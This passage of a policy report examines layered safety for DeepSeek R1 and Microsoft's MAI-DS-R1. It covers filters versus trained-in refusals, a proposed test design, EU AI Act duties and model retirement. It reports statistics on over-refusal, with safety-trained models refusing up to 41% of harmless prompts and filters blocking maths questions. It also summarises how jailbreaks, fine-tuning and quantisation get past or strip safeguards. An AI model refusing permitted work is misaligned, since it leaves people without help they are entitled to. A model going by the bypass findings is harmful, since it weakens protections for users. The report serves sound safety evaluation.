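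MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also covers two models, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, with and without a filter. Both rose from "Fair" to "Good" with output moderation. "Fair" means 1.5 to 3 times as many bad answers as a reference system, and "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many. The fraction of bad answers that remained after moderation could therefore be anywhere from 0.17 to almost 1.

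### The missing experiment

The experiment that would answer the question for R1 needs four systems:

| | No filter | Same filter |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Neither protection | Wrapper only |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Post-training only | Both |

Azure AI Content Safety is available as a separate service, so a tester could apply it to downloaded copies of both models. Both copies should use the same weight precision, and the filter's version and thresholds should stay fixed. One judge should grade all four systems without knowing which is which, and grade the reasoning text separately from the answer.

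The tester should give every system the same plain requests and ready-made jailbreaks. For these, the tester would run each model only once, save the answers, and then pass the prompts and saved answers through the filter. Any difference between the filtered and unfiltered results would then come from the filter, not from random variation in the model's wording. The tester should also publish the result for every request, because totals don't show which requests both layers missed.

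Testing against an attacker who adapts requires a separate run on each of the four systems, with the same number of attempts in each. Results from attacks on single layers can't replace these runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed succeeded on 57% of requests when they attacked a stack of six weaker defences around Vicuna, but only 47% had got past all six when they attacked each defence separately.

The sample has to be larger than Microsoft's. Suppose the model still gives unsafe answers to eight of 400 requests (2%) with both protections in place. The 95% confidence interval would be about 0.9% to 3.9%, which would rule out a large overlap between the layers but not a small one. Cybercrime alone needs several hundred requests, because 52 were too few to show even whether post-training helped. Copyright requests should be scored separately.

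The experiment must also count false refusals of harmless requests, which safety training can greatly increase. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a small distilled R1 and two safety-trained versions of it on harmless prompts from XSTest. The original refused 1.6% of the prompts, while the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. Filters also vary widely. In Unit 42's test, with every setting at its strictest, the three platforms' input filters blocked 1, 6 and 131 of 1,000 harmless prompts, and 95 of the 131 were mathematics questions.

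The most useful harmless requests for testing would closely resemble the harmful ones, as in the 417 matched pairs that Xin and colleagues used. False refusals add up across the two layers, as they do across the rules of a guardrail. If MAI-DS-R1 refused 5% of harmless requests and the filter blocked 3%, between 5% and 8% would go unanswered, depending on how many were stopped by both.

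## Who keeps the protection when a layer is switched off or left behind

A content filter works only on the service that runs it, so someone who runs a downloaded copy of R1 has only the refusals trained into the model, and further training can weaken those. The law adds little protection. R1's licence disclaims responsibility, the hosts leave most safety settings to their customers, and the EU's AI Act requires little safety work for a model of R1's size.

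### Four users of the original R1

When a bank's customer uses an R1 assistant that runs on Azure with the default filter, the filter checks her prompt and the answer. R1 itself may refuse to answer, and the bank may hide the reasoning text. She can't see or change these protections, so she will probably never know if the bank loosens the filter.

A games company on Azure sets the violence filter to block only high-severity text and keeps the default limits on hate, sexual content and self-harm. The filter now allows medium-severity violent text, which includes instructions for hurting a person, so R1's own refusals are the main protection against those instructions. If the company opts out of the filter completely, R1's refusals become the main protection on every subject. Either choice applies to all the company's players, including any children.

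A start-up that calls R1 on Bedrock without a guardrail has only the model's own refusals to block harmful output. The host still knows who pays the bill and can close the account. The start-up can also create a guardrail and name it in its next request.

A hobbyist running a downloaded copy gets the same refusals as the start-up but has no host. He can install a filter himself, but he has no reason to if he wants harmful answers.

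| User of the original R1 | Filter | R1's own refusals | Who can switch the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's customer | Full default | Yes | The bank |
| Games company | Weaker on violence | Yes | The company |
| Start-up on Bedrock | None | Yes | Already absent |
| Hobbyist | None, unless he adds one | Yes, until someone retrains the model | The hobbyist |

Post-training a model to be safer helps users without a filter most. In Microsoft's test, it cut harmful answers from about 44 to 21 per 100 requests, so a hobbyist who downloaded MAI-DS-R1 instead of R1 would get about 23 fewer. If the bank's filter let through a tenth of either model's harmful answers, its customers would get only about two fewer per 100 requests (2.1 instead of 4.4). Retraining a model therefore does little for the customers of a host with a good filter, and most of the benefit goes to people who use the weights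 elsewhere.

### Updating a filter and repairing a model

When a new jailbreak starts to circulate, a host can update its classifiers once and protect every customer who uses them, as AWS does with Bedrock Guardrails.

The weights are harder to repair, even on a host's own servers. Microsoft keeps a model's weights fixed while it is in regular service on Azure, and its security patches to the surrounding software do not affect the model's outputs. If R1 is vulnerable to a particular jailbreak, it will remain so on Azure until Microsoft replaces the model, and only the filter can be improved in the meantime.

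Nobody has central control over downloaded copies. DeepSeek can publish a better version, as it did with R1-0528, but it cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one. Struppek and colleagues, whose jailbreaks nearly always worked on V4-Pro, regard this as a basic risk of releasing weights, because one shared jailbreak can work indefinitely. Their organisation, FAR.AI, reports weaknesses to the developer when a patch is possible. Otherwise, it shares them with the wider community so that companies using the model can protect themselves.

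A careful company that downloads R1 can put a filter around it, switch to MAI-DS-R1 or train the model further itself. But none of these steps changes anyone else's copy, and the people most likely to misuse R1 are the least likely to take them.

### How durable are trained-in refusals?

Refusals trained into a model remain when it is downloaded, but later changes to the weights may remove them. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that further training can weaken these refusals in many open models, including distilled versions of R1. It advises teams that adapt a model to retest its safety as well as its abilities.

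That advice matters for honest users too. A hospital that trains MAI-DS-R1 on its own records to improve the model's medical answers might remove some refusals without noticing, because the model would still do well on medical questions. Storing the weights at lower precision may have a similar effect, since it brought back political censorship in a smaller version of Perplexity's R1-1776.

Nobody appears to have measured how much further training it takes to weaken the full MAI-DS-R1's new refusals. Microsoft's result for smaller models makes it unsafe to assume that the refusals would last.

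### Should developers or deployers add the protection?

DeepSeek advises companies that deploy R1 to add their own filter. The best argument for this division of work is that deployers know their users and can set a filter to suit them, whereas refusals trained into the weights are the same for everyone who downloads the model.

Releasing a model's weights also has benefits. Outside researchers could study R1's censorship, and Microsoft could retrain the model, only because DeepSeek had released the weights. EU lawmakers gave open models lighter duties partly because they expected such models to help research and innovation.

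Critics reply that a model whose safety depends on its host is unsafe in the hands of anyone who avoids that host. Someone who wants help with an attack can choose a service without a filter or run the weights privately. An attacker who runs the weights privately is also the deployer, so asking deployers to add a filter won't stop them.

DeepSeek's advice is sound for firms that want a safe product, but it does not answer this objection. Stronger refusals in the weights answer it only in part, because an attacker with enough skill and the right hardware may remove them. They would still stop people who lack either. The full R1 model needs hardware that is out of reach for most hobbyists, but a criminal group may be able to rent it.

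The two positions also differ on what counts as success. A deployer can reasonably judge a filter by the harmful answers that reach its own users, but a critic worried about biological weapons cares about the least protected copy anywhere, and no host's filter can make that copy safer.

### What the licence and the hosts' terms assign

R1's MIT licence only requires people to keep the copyright and licence notice. It doesn't require a filter or forbid harmful uses, though the law still applies to those uses. Someone who removes R1's refusals therefore doesn't breach the licence, which also provides the model "as is", without a warranty, and disclaims liability for what results from its use.

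AWS's model card for R1 links to the same DeepSeek licence file under "End User License Agreements and Terms of Use". AWS recommends guardrails but does not make them a condition of access.

Microsoft takes on more of the work for customers who rent a platform or a finished application. It says it manages the computing infrastructure and hosting, and runs safety systems that include abuse detection. It sells DeepSeek's later V4-Pro under a single licence and with Microsoft support, according to its catalogue page for the model, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. The customer still chooses the filter settings.

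The bank's customer normally has an agreement only with the bank. If R1 gives her dangerous advice, she would have to start with the bank, even if the fault is in weights that DeepSeek trained or in a filter that Microsoft runs.

### Who is the provider under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository remains the provider. So the provider of R1 is probably DeepSeek, not Azure or Bedrock, which offered it later. A company that builds R1 into a product can be the provider of that product, under separate rules.

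As R1's provider, DeepSeek owes surprisingly little. The strictest duties, including adversarial testing and reducing risks, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek reported training V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a third of the threshold, and R1's later training added much less. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but otherwise the Act does not require DeepSeek to test R1 with jailbreaks or to make it refuse anything.

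R1's open licence reduces the duties further. Providers of openly licensed models need not prepare technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. DeepSeek could have banned some dangerous uses without losing these exemptions, since the Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions in an open licence.

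V4-Pro is closer to the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Microsoft's catalogue page gives 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, which implies at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. About 34 trillion tokens would reach the threshold, and V4-Pro's later training also counts. If the total is above 10²⁵, DeepSeek has to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks despite the open licence. Adding a filter would not exempt the model, because the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to exclude a model from the systemic-risk class, though it does count them towards the duty to reduce risk.

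### When a modifier becomes a provider

Microsoft changed R1 and released the result, MAI-DS-R1, under its own name, but that alone does not make it the model's provider. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

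Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 on far less than a third of V3-Base's training total, which would be about 4.9 trillion tokens. It used about 460,000 examples, so reaching that amount in one pass would require an average of more than ten million tokens per example. R1 can handle only 128,000 tokens at a time.

This test measures the size of a modification, not its effect on safety. Microsoft roughly halved R1's harmful answers with far less computing than the test's threshold, and someone could also train the refusals away while staying well below it. The Commission admits few modifications currently meet its test and says it may change its approach. The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on them, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

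Anyone who modifies a model and counts as a provider has to document only the modification. Microsoft, for instance, would have to describe its 460,000 examples but not the web pages and books that DeepSeek used.

Both companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models, because R1 and MAI-DS-R1 were on the market before August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 left their schedule unchanged, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments delayed the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. A firm that uses R1 to screen job applicants, for example, would benefit from that delay.

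### Does Microsoft's data summary meet the EU rules?

Microsoft (2025) published a summary of MAI-DS-R1's training data, last updated on 10 December. Its headings resemble those of the EU's compulsory template, but it would not satisfy the requirements. The European Commission (2025) asks for the date the model entered the EU market and, if the model modifies another, the original's name and a link to its summary. Microsoft's summary omits all three, and mentions R1 only as part of the name "MAI-DS-R1".

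Microsoft did much better in August 2026 with a model it had built itself, as Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) shows:

| Item | MAI-DS-R1 | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model it is based on | No entry | Not applicable |
| Date on the EU market | No entry | 12 August 2026 |
| EU representative | No entry | Contact address |
| Public datasets | Names Tulu 3 | Names GitHub, Wikipedia and Common Crawl |
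| AI-generated data | "Yes" | Names the models and explains their use |

The summary for MAI-DS-R1 also contradicts itself. Microsoft states that text is not part of the training data, then lists the 460,000 examples, which are text, under "other". Microsoft answers the question about personal data only by saying that it follows all relevant laws.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, criticised the same kind of answer in Microsoft's summary for another model, Phi-4. In *Phi-4* (2026), the group gave that summary a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, assuming that readers would take it as an answer to the EU template.

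That assumption is doubtful for MAI-DS-R1. Microsoft is probably not the model's provider under the Commission's test, and even if it is, its summary is not due until August 2027. The gaps are therefore not evidence of a breach.

Microsoft may have written the summary mainly for California. California's *Civil Code section 3111* required developers to publish details of their training data by 1 January 2026, three weeks after the date on Microsoft's summary. Several of Microsoft's questions closely follow the Californian list, including those on patents, consumer groups and whether the developer cleaned the data. The law, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, also covers fine-tuning that materially changes a model's performance, and sets no minimum amount of computing for it.

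Even a complete summary under either law would describe the data that went into a model but reveal little about its safety. The summary does not have to state how often the model gives harmful answers or whether its refusals persist after further training.

### What retirement takes away

The hosts have been withdrawing R1 and its variants, and their notices differ in what they suggest customers do next:

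| Platform | Model | Retirement date | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | MAI-DS-R1 | 27 February 2026 | Any DeepSeek model in the catalogue |
| Azure | R1-0528 | 13 July 2026 (scheduled) | None listed |
| Azure | R1 | 13 August 2026 (scheduled) | None listed |
| Google Cloud | R1-0528 | 21 October 2026 (scheduled) | Run R1 on machines the customer manages |
| Bedrock | R1 | 30 March 2027 (scheduled) | Any active model |

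Microsoft suggested "any DeepSeek model" as a replacement for MAI-DS-R1, which is odd because that still included the original R1 when MAI-DS-R1 was retired. Microsoft had retrained R1 to improve its safety, so a customer who took the advice literally could have gone back to the original's weaker refusals and political censorship.

Google Cloud steers customers towards running R1 themselves. They can still add a filter, but they also have to maintain the model. On Bedrock, AWS warns existing customers that they may lose access to R1 after 15 days without using it, and that prices may rise before the model is retired. AWS will not move them to another model automatically.

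A customer who replaces R1 with another model on Bedrock can keep using the same guardrail by naming it in requests to the new model, but loses the refusals trained into R1. Someone who downloads R1 keeps those refusals but loses the guardrail.

No host appears to have announced stricter default filters for DeepSeek's later models. On Azure, the catalogue overviews of V4-Pro and the smaller *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, Microsoft's version, describe design and performance but don't mention a filter. The default filter may still apply, since Microsoft sets it for its models in general. Neither overview repeats the warning on R1's card that the model was less aligned than others.
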